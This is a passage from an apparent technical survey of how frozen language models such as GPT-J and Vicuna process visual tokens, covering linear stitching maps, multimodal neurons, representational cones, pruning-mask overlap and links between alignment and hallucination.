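A linear map could work even if the two models arranged kinds of object in completely unrelated ways. A matrix that takes vectors with d numbers can send any d linearly independent vectors to any d targets. BEIT's outputs have 1,024 numbers, so if its average vectors for 1,000 kinds of object were linearly independent, a matrix could send each one to whatever input makes GPT-J produce the right name. Photographs of the same kind of object would only need to have similar vectors. Shared structure becomes necessary when the matrix has to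 handle many more concepts than it has input dimensions, or concepts missing from its training captions.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this effect in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They generated a cluster of random vectors for each class and trained a stitch from these into an image classifier. When the stitch fed into the later part of the network, the classifier sorted the vectors with 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unmodified classifier on real photographs. The random vectors contained no knowledge of the world that the classifier could share. The researchers think the clusters only had to be well separated for the stitch to work.

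Their result doesn't carry over directly to LiMBeR. Accuracy was below 5% when the noise entered before either of the first two blocks, and LiMBeR's visual tokens enter GPT-J at the start. Captioning also requires combining many words, while a classifier only has to pick one label. Smith and colleagues call the idea of shared concepts intuitive for captioning, but they object to treating a successful stitch as proof of it.

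A related problem concerns the vectors that the map produces. There are two ways to train it:

- task loss matching: minimise the error in the receiving model's output
- direct matching: minimise ‖W · z − t‖, where t is the vector that the receiving model would normally have at that point

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared direct matching with task loss matching on small image classifiers. As a basic check, they stitched together layers of the same network and tested whether each layer came out as most similar to itself, as it should. Direct matching gave this result every time, but task loss matching did so for only 64% of layers in a ResNet and 24% in a vision transformer. Balogh and Jelasity argue that training on the task leads the map to produce vectors that are unlike the receiving layers' normal inputs but still yield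 correct outputs.

LiMBeR's caption loss is a form of task loss matching, and Merullo and colleagues describe the resulting visual tokens as soft prompts that match no discrete words. *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) also uses a linear map and a frozen language model, but adds a second loss term to align the visual and text representations.

### Testing the structure directly

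Merullo and colleagues also compared the models' structure without generating captions. They used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether items that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, and found little similarity. The linear-map hypothesis could still hold, because a linear map can change the distances between items by stretching some directions and shrinking others.

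Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, ran a stricter test. They represented each concept by an average image vector and by the average state of its word across Wikipedia sentences. They then looked for the matrix Ω that best maps the image vectors A onto the word vectors B:

minimise ‖ΩA − B‖, with ΩᵀΩ = I

The condition on the right allows only rotations and reflections, so the map preserves all distances and angles. The researchers fitted it on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest, which rules out arbitrary pairing.

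With the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates for 64.1% of the new concepts, and was the nearest for about one in twenty. When the researchers shuffled the words, the first figure fell to 0.1%. MAE, an encoder trained without labels in much the same way as BEIT, still reached 54% to 57%, depending on how varied a concept's images were. These results are better evidence than LiMBeR for a shared arrangement of concepts, but only a coarse one, because Li and colleagues describe 100 neighbours as roughly a broad class of meanings.

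Later work has found that this similarity is limited. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the overall similarity between vision and language models drops substantially once the similarity scores are calibrated. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remains, but that alone doesn't guarantee that one matrix can align the whole space. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that vision and language models are much less alike than two models of the same kind.

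Li and colleagues made their word vectors by averaging states from inside a language model, where the surrounding sentence has influenced them. LiMBeR's visual tokens instead enter at the input, alongside plain word embeddings. Even a perfect match in Li and colleagues' test would not mean that the visual token for a dog lies near the input embedding of "dog", so researchers had to decode LiMBeR's tokens to find out where they lie.

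## Neurons in GPT-J that turn visual tokens into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) decoded the visual tokens of the BEIT version of LiMBeR and found no words that described the image. They then searched GPT-J for neurons that respond to parts of an image and promote related words. They concluded that the translation from images into language happens inside the language model.

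"Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers" uses BEIT because it had learned from images alone and GPT-J from text alone. The paper compares this pairing to a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688, about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew only by touch. In LiMBeR, a single matrix trained on captions joins the two models, so either the matrix or GPT-J has to turn visual features into words.

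### Comparing visual tokens with random vectors

The researchers took 1,000 photographs from COCO, applied the embedding lens to each image's 196 visual tokens, and kept the five vocabulary entries nearest to each token. Because the lens returns words for any vector, they also applied it to 1,000 random vectors of the same length.

They scored the resulting words with CLIPScore and BERTScore. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits an image. BERTScore uses word vectors from the language model BERT to compare a text with captions that people wrote for the image.

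| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Words nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | 0.3286 |
| Words nearest to visual tokens | 19.17 | 0.3291 |
| Nouns from human captions | 27.89 | 0.4470 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.5251 |

The visual tokens did no better than chance on either measure. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions rather than averages, also showed no significant difference between the real and random CLIPScores (D = 0.037, p > 0.5). This D means that the shares of real and random scores below any cutoff differed by at most 3.7 percentage points. For the nouns from human captions, D was above 0.9.

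For a photograph of a snowboarder on a snowy slope, the vocabulary entries nearest to one visual token were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". GPT-J still captioned the image "A person jumping on the ice."

Even the highest scores for each image were no better than chance, which suggests that the averages weren't hiding a few meaningful visual tokens among the many that come from patches of background in such a photograph. A more serious concern is that both measures compare words with the whole picture or its captions, so a token whose neighbours correctly described a patch as "white" or "smooth" would score low.

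Some of the visual tokens also share a neighbour, which independent random vectors would rarely do. These scores don't capture that difference. The entry "+++" was among the five nearest to at least six of the 35 tokens that the researchers list for the snowboarder, so these tokens probably have a component in common, much as ClipCap's prefixes for different images did.

### Whether soft prompts are word-like

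Researchers had already disagreed about how to interpret such neighbours for soft prompts in text-only models. Lester and colleagues found that the words nearest to a trained vector formed clusters, and inferred that the vectors were "word-like". When they trained prompts on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the nearest words often included "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about 20% of the questions were about nature or science.

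Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warn that comparing the two directly may therefore be misleading.

A vector's nearest word can mean little, because even a random vector has one. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a given word embedding is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the best match among 50,000 words would reach only about 0.07. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports that, for a prompt trained to make a model's answers concise, the nearest entries were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosines of about 0.09. Schwettmann and colleagues' scores depend only on which words the lens returns, so they don't show whether the visual tokens were any closer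 to words than this.

Patel and colleagues describe a more direct test, replacing each trained vector with its nearest word and running the model again. The prompt then loses all its benefit, which is strong evidence that the nearest words don't capture what makes a soft prompt work. This result is still compatible with Lester and colleagues' clusters, because a vector can have a small component in the direction of relevant words while its effect comes mostly from the rest of the vector.

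Other methods may recover more. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports that soft prompts become readable when trained inside a sentence. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) describes InSPEcT, a method that copies a soft prompt's internal activations into a second prompt that asks the model to describe the task. But according to the same paper, no method yet reliably translates soft prompts into fluent text.

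For LiMBeR, the comparison with random vectors therefore supports only the conclusion that the input embeddings nearest to the visual tokens don't describe the image. The tokens might still resemble other text vectors, such as the states of words in the middle of a sentence. Krojer and colleagues later made that comparison and challenged the broader conclusion that visual tokens are uninterpretable.

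### Scoring a neuron's contribution to a word

If the words are not in the input, GPT-J's layers must produce them. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for the source in the MLPs, which compute

m = W_out · GELU(W_in · h)

Here h is the state at one position, and GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. A *neuron* is one of the 16,384 numbers between the two matrices. Its weights in W_in determine what activates it. Its weights in W_out form a vector, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream.

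GPT-J has 28 layers and therefore 458,752 such neurons. To find the relevant ones, the researchers had GPT-J caption each image and took the first noun in the caption, c. They then gave every neuron a score at every visual token:

g = Z · ∂y_c/∂Z

Z is the neuron's value before GELU, and y_c is the logit of the noun. The derivative shows how much the logit would change if Z changed slightly. Multiplying it by Z estimates the effect of reducing Z all the way to zero, which turns the neuron off:

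y_c(Z) − y_c(0) ≈ Z · ∂y_c/∂Z

Measuring this effect exactly would take about 90 million runs of the model for each image, one for every combination of neuron and visual token. The estimate needs only one backward pass, but Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic. It assumes that the logit changes linearly as the neuron turns off, and it can miss neurons that duplicate each other. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "horse", a small change to one has little effect, so both can get low scores even though the model needs one of them.

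Each neuron's contribution is small. The highest score in the published examples is 0.0214, which corresponds to a change of about 2% in the odds of the word.

### Decoding what a neuron writes

To find out which words a neuron promotes, the researchers next multiplied its output vector by GPT-J's output matrix and listed the ten highest-ranked tokens. This applies the logit lens to one neuron's weights instead of a whole hidden state, so it also ignores what the later layers do.

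A neuron counted as readable if at least seven of its ten tokens were English dictionary words of three letters or more. About half of the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image passed. This filter doesn't use the image, so it can't by itself make the words match the image.

The readable neurons' words matched the images better than chance. On 1,000 COCO images, they scored 23.43 on CLIPScore, compared with 21.74 when the researchers paired neurons with the wrong images. On BERTScore, they scored 0.3848, compared with 0.3627 for the wrong pairings.

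GPT-J's own captions scored 23.62 on CLIPScore, and Schwettmann and colleagues describe the neurons as competitive with the captions. That comparison favors the neurons, because it uses the highest neuron score for each image but only one caption. The mismatched neurons are a fairer baseline, and the improvement over them was modest.

The unreadable half of the neurons may matter too. One neuron in layer 9, whose top tokens include "lihood", "/**" and "Advertisements", was among the 20 highest-scoring neurons for five of the seven images that the researchers list in detail. It evidently contributes to many captions without promoting any word that describes the picture.

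### The horse neuron

Schwettmann and colleagues' main example is neuron 2019 in layer 14. It is active at visual tokens that cover a horse, and its output vector decodes to words such as "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". At layer 14, these tokens' states have a large component in the direction that activates the neuron, so the MLP adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream at those positions. Attention in a later layer can then carry the information to a text position.

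To measure how precisely a neuron locates an object, the researchers arranged its activations at the 196 visual tokens in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarged the grid to the size of the image. They kept the region with the strongest activations and compared it with an outline of the object from COCO:

IoU = area covered by both / area covered by either

An IoU (intersection over union) of 1 is a perfect match. On one photograph, the horse neuron, which has the clearest label, scored 0.36. Four others scored higher, including one that decodes to "ride" and "riders" (0.53) and one that decodes to "herd", "racing" and "horses" (0.52). Averaging the activations of all the top neurons gave 0.68. The system therefore seems to locate the horse through several overlapping neurons.

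The "riders" and "herd" neurons also scored in the top seven for an image whose other top neurons decode mostly to words about cars and traffic, so they may respond to something broader than horses, such as riding or transport.

Across 12 kinds of object, the top neurons matched the objects' outlines better than random neurons from the same layers did. The researchers also selected neurons using training images from ten ImageNet classes. When tested on new images, these neurons were most active on their own class, so the method doesn't just find neurons that respond to every picture.

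### Where the neurons are

Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10. The horse neuron is in a later layer than most, and so is neuron 9058 in layer 12, another of the researchers' examples. Schwettmann and colleagues found that neuron 9058 promotes words such as "swimming" and "fishes" and is most active on parts of images that show water.

The design of the score partly explains the concentration in early layers. The score covers neurons at the visual tokens, which can affect the caption only through attention in later layers. No attention follows the last layer, so its neurons must all score zero at those positions, and neurons in later layers generally have fewer opportunities to affect the caption. The result shows where processing at the visual tokens matters most for the first noun, but GPT-J could process the image further at the text positions in later layers.

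The contribution can also come mostly from one place in the image. For the image with cars and traffic, 19 of the 20 highest scores came from the same visual token.

### Removing the neurons

The scores are only estimates, so the researchers also removed up to 6,400 neurons (1.4% of GPT-J's total) in order of score and measured the effect. Removing all 6,400 lowered the probability of the original noun by 80% on average across the COCO validation images. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

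Removing neurons also changed the captions. "A man and his horse" became "the soldiers on the road" after 100 neurons were removed, but stayed the same after 6,400 random neurons were removed. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" after the removal of 100 neurons and "a tiger" after the removal of 3,200. A caption about a cake with a message written on it stayed the same until 800 neurons were removed.

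The altered captions remained grammatical, so removing the neurons hadn't simply disabled GPT-J's ability to write. This is the study's best evidence that a small share of the neurons accounts for much of the image's effect on the caption.

Random neurons are a weak control, though, because many neurons are nearly inactive on any given input and removing them does nothing. A stricter test would remove neurons that are just as active on the image but have low scores, or neurons that scored highly for a different image. Ranking neurons by their estimated effect on a word and then measuring their effect on the same word is also somewhat circular. The experiment confirms that the estimate works for large groups of neurons, but not that each neuron does what its decoded words suggest.

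The study also leaves open how much of the translation happens in GPT-J. The trained matrix may have learned to produce the directions that activate existing neurons such as the horse neuron. In that case it would already sort the image content into a form GPT-J can use, even though no word embedding lies nearby. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate how a neuron's concept arises from earlier representations. They also studied only one system. Its image encoder, BEIT, conveys the names of objects less well than LiMBeR's other encoders, so visual tokens from CLIP might have had more meaningful neighbours.

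### Similar neurons in later models

In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) tested how specific such neurons are in MiniGPT-4, which feeds visual tokens to the language model Llama-2. They edited an object out of a photograph, found the neurons whose activations changed most, and kept those with a large gradient-based score for the object's name. They compared these neurons with those chosen by Schwettmann and colleagues' method and by Pan and colleagues' method.

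Sato and Takagi then added noise to each group of neurons, only at the visual tokens. With the neurons from Schwettmann and colleagues' method, the object's name disappeared from 75% of the captions for images that contained it, but only 37% of the captions for images of other objects still named those objects. With Sato and Takagi's own neurons, the name disappeared from 77% of the captions, and 70% of the captions for other images still named their objects. For Pan and colleagues' neurons, the figures were 37% and 74%.

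The neurons chosen by Schwettmann and colleagues' method were thus important but not very specific to one object. In one case, adding noise to the neurons for "bear" reduced the caption to a string of Rs. But part of the damage may come from the neurons' position. They were mostly in early layers, so the noise passed through more of the model than noise added to Sato and Takagi's neurons, which were in the middle and later layers. Unlike removing neurons, adding noise can also push their activations far outside the normal range.

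Schwettmann and colleagues call the neurons they found multimodal because they respond to images and promote words. They did not test whether the horse neuron also responds to the written word "horse". In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) measured responses to both images and text in LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was trained further on images. For each of its 352,256 neurons, they took the 50 strongest responses among 23,000 pairs of images and descriptions and checked whether the neuron was highly active on visual tokens, text tokens or both.

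With a threshold of 80% of these examples, 5.4% of neurons were visual, 14.2% were textual and 5.5% were multimodal. Another 5.7% responded strongly to neither images nor text, and the remaining 69% (approximately) had no clear type. One multimodal neuron was active both on the parts of a photograph that showed doughnuts and on the word itself. Multimodal neurons were more common in the later layers, and visual and textual neurons in the early and middle layers.

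Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe what each neuron responds to, and tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. The average correlation was 0.235 for multimodal neurons and 0.160 for visual ones. Descriptions based on randomly chosen examples did almost as well for the visual neurons, at 0.140. The doughnut neuron is therefore much easier to describe than a typical one.

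The concentration of multimodal neurons in late layers is compatible with Schwettmann and colleagues' finding for layers 5 to 10. A neuron can turn a visual token into a word without responding to text, so Xu and colleagues could have classified it as visual rather than multimodal. The studies also used different language models, and only LLaVA's language model had been trained on images.

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) selected neurons in the same LLaVA model by their contribution to the output. It found little overlap between the neurons that mattered most when an image triggered the model's knowledge and those that did when text triggered it. This suggests that the model may use largely different neurons to reach the same answer from an image and from text. Both groups were mainly in the deeper layers. The paper attributes this to LLaVA's design, which maps visual features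 directly into the language model's input space. LiMBeR does the same, but its top neurons were mostly in early layers, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

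## How visual and text tokens differ inside an unchanged Vicuna

The multimodal-neuron study compared LiMBeR's visual tokens with plain word embeddings, which GPT-J uses only at its input. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) followed image, video and sound tokens through every layer of a frozen language model and compared them with the states of caption words in the same layer. They concluded that visual tokens are never fully translated into text, but that largely the same weights process both.

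They wanted to explain why frozen language models can handle such inputs. The connector might turn an image into something like text in a foreign language, so the language model receives only text. If it doesn't, the model might process the unfamiliar vectors with a separate set of weights, or its usual weights might work for them too.

### Single-task models and LLaVA variants

Most of the analysis uses Vicuna-7B. For the single-task models, Shukor and Cord trained a separate connector on each dataset. Each connector is a small transformer that condenses the encoder's output into 10 tokens. The image, video and sound encoders were not trained on captions.

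Such systems can perform well. One with a CLIP encoder, the language model OPT and about 7 million trained weights scored 132.8 CIDEr on COCO captions and 63.5% on VQAv2. Frozen and LiMBeR scored much lower, but their connectors had not been trained on the test tasks.

The researchers also wanted models that use one connector for many tasks. LLaVA-1.5 does this, but its standard training changes Vicuna as well, so they trained three variants that leave Vicuna frozen:

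| Model | Vicuna | Connector pretrained first | Type of connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | trained | yes | MLP |
| LLaVA-1.5-2 | frozen | yes | MLP |
| LLaVA-1.5-3 | frozen | no | MLP |
| LLaVA-1.5-4 | frozen | no | transformer |

Most of the published comparisons use LLaVA-1.5-4, which is closest to the single-task models.

### Averages and closest pairs

An image and its caption give two sets of vectors, p₁ … p_N and t₁ … t_M, at each layer. Shukor and Cord mainly compared the averages of the two sets:

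SimAvg = cos(mean of all pᵢ, mean of all tⱼ)

For some results they instead took the closest pair:

MaxSim = the highest cos(pᵢ, tⱼ) over all i and j

Suppose a caption has two tokens, "dog" at (1, 0) and "sofa" at (0, 1), and the image has two visual tokens, at (1, 0) and (0, −1). The caption and image averages are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are perpendicular, so SimAvg is 0. MaxSim is 1, because the first visual token matches "dog" exactly.

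An average over all visual tokens could hide the ones that closely match text. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that some visual tokens cluster close to text while others form isolated groups, and that removing tokens near text harms performance more than removing the same number of isolated ones.

MaxSim has the opposite weakness, because its best match would tend to be closer with more visual tokens even if the vectors were unrelated. For a 12-token caption, it takes the best of 120 pairs when there are 10 visual tokens and the best of 6,912 when there are 576.

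Shukor and Cord found that the similarity between images and captions rises through the layers on both measures. But in the single-task models, it did not rise when they averaged over all pairs or took the least similar pair. They infer that not all visual tokens align with text or need to do so.

### Separate cones

Vectors that share a large component point in roughly the same direction and form a *narrow cone*. Researchers had already found such cones among the internal states of text-only models. Shukor and Cord found one cone for text tokens and another for visual tokens. In the residual stream, SimAvg between the two cones was only about 0.1 for the single-task models and 0.15 for LLaVA-1.5-4.

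Later measurements at the input of other vision-language models also show that visual and text tokens are separate. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.21 between tokens of the same kind and 0.02 between image and text tokens. A linear probe told the two kinds apart without error. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) found a cosine of 0.38 among visual tokens but only 0.04 among text tokens, so text may not form a narrow cone until the model's layers have processed it.

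Averaging makes cones look narrower than they are. Suppose all visual tokens have the same length and a common component, and are otherwise unrelated. A cosine of 0.38 then means that the common component makes up 38% of each token's squared length. Averaging 10 tokens per image keeps this component but cancels much of the rest, which raises the cosine between two images to

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.62/10) = 0.86

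Consistent with this, Shukor and Cord saw less of a cone when they used the median similarity between individual tokens.

The single-task models also had separate cones for images, video and sound. The separation may come from the connectors rather than the type of input, because each dataset had its own connector. Two connectors trained separately on images might also produce different common components.

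More generally, separate cones don't rule out shared content. The visual token for a dog and the state of the word "dog" could have identical content that makes up only a tenth of each vector's squared length. The rest of the visual token would be a component common to all visual tokens, and the rest of the word's state would be one common to all text tokens. If these two components were perpendicular, the cosine would be 0.1, about what Shukor and Cord measured. The low cosine therefore shows that visual tokens as a whole are not text-like, but not that their individual content differs from that of words. Subtracting the average of each kind of token before comparing them would test whether it does.

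### Longer vectors that turn more slowly

Visual token vectors were also longer than text token vectors, in every layer of the single-task models and in the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-4. In the single-task models, they grew longer as the connector trained. Krojer and colleagues found that visual token vectors were longer in all nine of their combinations of language model and vision encoder, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

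Shukor and Cord then measured the cosine similarity between a token's states in successive layers. Text tokens changed drastically in the early layers, while visual tokens changed much less throughout.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, offer an explanation based on length. Before each attention or MLP step, the language model rescales its copy of the residual stream, so the size of the update hardly depends on how long the original vector is. If the update has length C and makes an angle φ with the state h, it turns the state by an angle θ:

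tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

In the standard LLaVA-1.5, the average measured length is 39.96 for visual tokens and 1.08 for text embeddings. A perpendicular update of length 1 would turn a text token of average length by 43° but an average visual token by only 1.4°. The cosine between the old and new states would be 0.73 for the text token and 0.9997 for the visual token.

Visual tokens thus change direction slowly partly because their vectors are long. This slow change doesn't mean that the layers compute little at visual positions, since updates of the same size produce very different cosines for vectors of different lengths.

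A difference in length doesn't always lead to different rates of change, though. In Ovis 2.5, which builds visual tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, the average lengths were 64.00 and 1.38, yet both kinds of token changed at similar rates. But when Li, Xue and colleagues trained LLaVA-style models with an extra step that matched the lengths, the rates became more similar. This supports their explanation for models of that type.

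Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, tried to measure how much the changes matter by copying states from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma, an 18-layer model, into layers 15–17. They measured the effect on the predicted next word by KL divergence, which is 0 if the prediction stays the same. It averaged 0.20 when they replaced the visual tokens' states and 34.23 when they replaced the text tokens' states. They conclude that visual tokens undergo little or no transformation.

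The comparison exaggerates the difference because the text tokens included the final position, where an early state would directly ruin the prediction. The visual tokens could affect the prediction only through attention in the few remaining layers. Copying the early visual states into the middle layers, which have more attention layers after them, had a larger effect of 0.89.

Shukor and Cord also skipped the MLP computations for some visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, starting from a chosen layer, and performance fell only slightly. This does not necessarily contradict the importance of GPT-J's multimodal neurons, which are in the MLPs. Most of those neurons were in layers 5 to 10, so skipping later MLPs would leave many of them in place, and the two findings also come from different systems.

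### Differences in decoded words

Shukor and Cord next applied the logit lens to visual and text tokens. They compared the full probability distributions over the vocabulary rather than checking whether the top words matched the image. The two sets of distributions overlapped somewhat at the first layer and diverged in later layers. The text-token distributions also changed more from layer to layer.

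This is further evidence that visual and text tokens differ. It is weak evidence about what visual tokens contain, because the logit lens decodes each state as a prediction of the next word, and training includes no next-word target at visual positions.

### Overlap among important weights

To find out whether images and text rely on the same weights, Shukor and Cord used Wanda, a method for removing unimportant weights from a model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, developed it to make language models smaller without retraining. It scores the weight that connects input j to output i as

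Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how large input j is across a set of examples. For each output, Wanda keeps the weights with the highest scores. The result is a *pruning mask*, a list of which weights to keep.

Shukor and Cord computed a mask for each dataset from a few hundred examples. For images, video and sound, they used only the tokens from the connector and left out the questions and captions. They removed 30% or 50% of the weights and compared the masks by IoU, this time dividing the number of weights in both masks by the number in either.

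In the single-task models, the IoU between GQA and VQAv2, both image tasks, was 0.69. GQA's IoU was 0.67 with AudioCaps, a set of captioned sound recordings, and 0.65 with the text of COCO captions. Changing from images to sound or text thus made little difference to the IoU.

Shukor and Cord don't give a chance baseline for these figures. If two random masks each keep a share p of the weights, their expected IoU is p/(2 − p). This is 0.54 when each keeps 70% and 0.33 when each keeps 50%, so the observed overlap is above chance, but less impressive than it looks without this baseline.

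Random masks are too easy a baseline because the factor |Wᵢⱼ| is the same for every dataset, so large weights tend to be included in every mask regardless of the input. A better control would compute a mask from meaningless vectors and measure its overlap with the others.

The LLaVA variants show a clearer difference between images and text. Masks from two image datasets had an IoU of about 0.95, and masks from two text datasets about 0.87, but image and text masks had an IoU of only about 0.6. This difference may be harder to see in the single-task models because even their two image tasks used separate connectors. Shukor and Cord acknowledge that some weights could be specific to one type of input, and that this is more likely in the LLaVA variants.

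In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a more selective method. They gave three vision-language models the same task in two forms, such as counting the objects in a picture or in a list of words. For each form, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. On average, these sets contained 15% of the components for images and 7% for text. After correction for chance, only 18% of components were common to both sets.

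The overlap was close to zero at the positions that held the image or the list, 12% at the question, and 38% at the final position. The parts that handled the question and produced the answer were still interchangeable between the two forms, so different components can perform similar functions.

The two studies define importance differently. A Wanda mask keeps at least half of all weights, chosen without measuring their effect on the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues looked for the few components that matter most for one task. They also studied models whose language parts had been trained on images, so their result doesn't directly refute Shukor and Cord's for a frozen Vicuna. Still, "largely the same weights" accurately describes only the broad Wanda masks.

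### Swapping masks between tasks

Shukor and Cord also tested whether a mask computed for one task would work for another. They removed the 30% of weights that scored lowest on the first task, then ran the model on the second. With a mask from OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, captioning performance fell by only about one CIDEr point. Masks from video, sound or plain text also worked fairly well for captioning images.

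This is better evidence than the IoU because it measures performance. But Sun and colleagues found that language models can often lose half their weights without much damage, so many of the removed weights may not have mattered for any task.

A stricter test kept only the weights that appeared in all of a group of masks from different types of input. The researchers did this with OPT, which removed 47% of its weights:

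| Weights kept | COCO captions | VQAv2 | AudioCaps | Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 132.8 | 63.5% | 68.2 | 35.7 |
| Task's own mask, 50% removed | 126.8 | 55.3% | 59.0 | 31.8 |
| Common to all masks, 47% removed | 106.8 | 51.8% | 23.2 | 8.5 |

The first, third and fourth columns of scores are CIDEr, and Clotho is another set of sound recordings with captions. Removing 47% of the weights at random brought almost every score to zero, so the common weights matter for both images and sound. But the models for describing sound lost most of their performance when they kept only the common weights, even though their own masks had removed slightly more weights. The common set evidently lacks weights that these models need.

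### Small corrections to the residual stream

Shukor and Cord explain these findings by how each layer updates the residual stream. Visual and text tokens start far apart, and each layer adds only a small correction, so they remain different. Within a layer, rescaling first gives both kinds of token a similar length. Attention and the MLP then compute corrections that are more alike than the tokens themselves.

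The similarity was highest just after self-attention, before the layer added the result to the residual stream. It reached about 0.45 there in the single-task models and 0.58 in LLaVA-1.5-4, compared with 0.1 and 0.15 in the residual stream. Shukor and Cord describe the layers as steering the two cones towards each other. They call the growing similarity *implicit multimodal alignment* because the training loss has no term for it.

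The peak after attention may have a simpler cause. Caption words can attend to the visual tokens before them, so text and visual positions draw on some of the same vectors and may receive similar corrections. Rising similarity between text and visual tokens also doesn't show which of them changed. Since text tokens change faster, much of the rise could come from caption words picking up information about the image.

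Shukor and Cord argue that language models generalise to images mainly because of this architecture, but their experiments can't establish that, because the models they used (OPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna) all have a residual stream and were all trained on large amounts of text. To separate the two factors, one would have to change either the architecture or the training while keeping the other the same.

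In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 and trained only its input and output layers, position embeddings and rescaling parameters on image classification. For comparison, they repeated this with random weights and with an LSTM, an older network that processes a sequence step by step.

| Frozen network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) |
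|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on text | 98.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 91.7% | 61.7% |
| LSTM with random weights | 70.9% | 34.4% |
| Improved LSTM with random weights | 92.5% | 43.5% |

The improved LSTM has residual connections, which let each layer add to its input, as in a transformer. On CIFAR-10, the random transformer still beat it by 18.2 percentage points, and training on text added another 6.5. Architecture therefore seems to matter a great deal for processing images. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) also found that training on text helps. On a test with 100 kinds of object, GPT-2 scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the same network trained from scratch.

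However, Lu and colleagues tested classification, which needs only a label, and they trained a new output layer to produce it. Shukor and Cord's models have to generate English text through a frozen output matrix, which a network with random weights could not do. In the Frozen experiments, even a system trained from scratch on captions answered no VQAv2 questions correctly. The architecture may help a language model process unfamiliar vectors, but it can't by itself explain correct captions and answers.

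Keeping visual tokens in the residual stream isn't essential either. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) compared models that receive visual tokens at the input with models that receive separate image vectors directly in each layer's attention. They trained the language model in both cases. With tokens at the input, the image and text cones gradually merged in the last layers. With direct injection, the image vectors changed abruptly between layers and never joined the text cone. The models with direct injection still performed almost as well on many tasks, but they were clearly worse on video and on reading text in images.

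### Correlations with accuracy and hallucination

Shukor and Cord also tested whether similarity between visual and text tokens predicts a model's performance. They compared saved versions of LLaVA-1.5-4 from different stages of training, then the four LLaVA variants. In both comparisons, models with higher similarity answered more questions correctly.

They also hallucinated less, meaning they less often reported objects that were not in the picture. The researchers measured this with COCO captions and with POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. They conclude that poor alignment is a main cause of hallucination and suggest using similarity as an indicator of model quality that takes little compute.

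The correlation does not establish what causes the better answers. Training may make a connector convey more about the image, which would improve the answers, and separately make its output more similar to text. The four variants also differ in several ways, and four models are too few to separate the effects. For example, LLaVA-1.5-3 may do better than LLaVA-1.5-4 because its MLP connector keeps all the visual tokens and so preserves more detail.

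To settle the question, researchers would need to change the similarity without changing the information in the visual tokens. They have tried something like this with models such as CLIP, whose separate encoders also place images and text in different regions of a shared space. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that two earlier studies found that narrowing this gap after training can worsen performance. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single effect across tasks. These results may not apply to LLaVA, because CLIP has no language model that processes both kinds of token together, but they are a reason not to assume that greater similarity would itself reduce hallucination.

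## What MAGMA and LLaVA change by training weights inside the language model

Most of the Vicuna experiments in the previous section left the model's weights unchanged. Many vision-language models also train weights inside the language model, in one of two ways. MAGMA keeps GPT-J's original weights but adds small modules, called *adapters*, to its layers and trains them. LLaVA changes its language model's original weights, but only in the second of its two training stages.

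| System | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiMBeR | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA, first stage | frozen | trained | frozen |
| MAGMA | trained | trained | original weights frozen, adapters trained |
| LLaVA, second stage | frozen | trained | trained |

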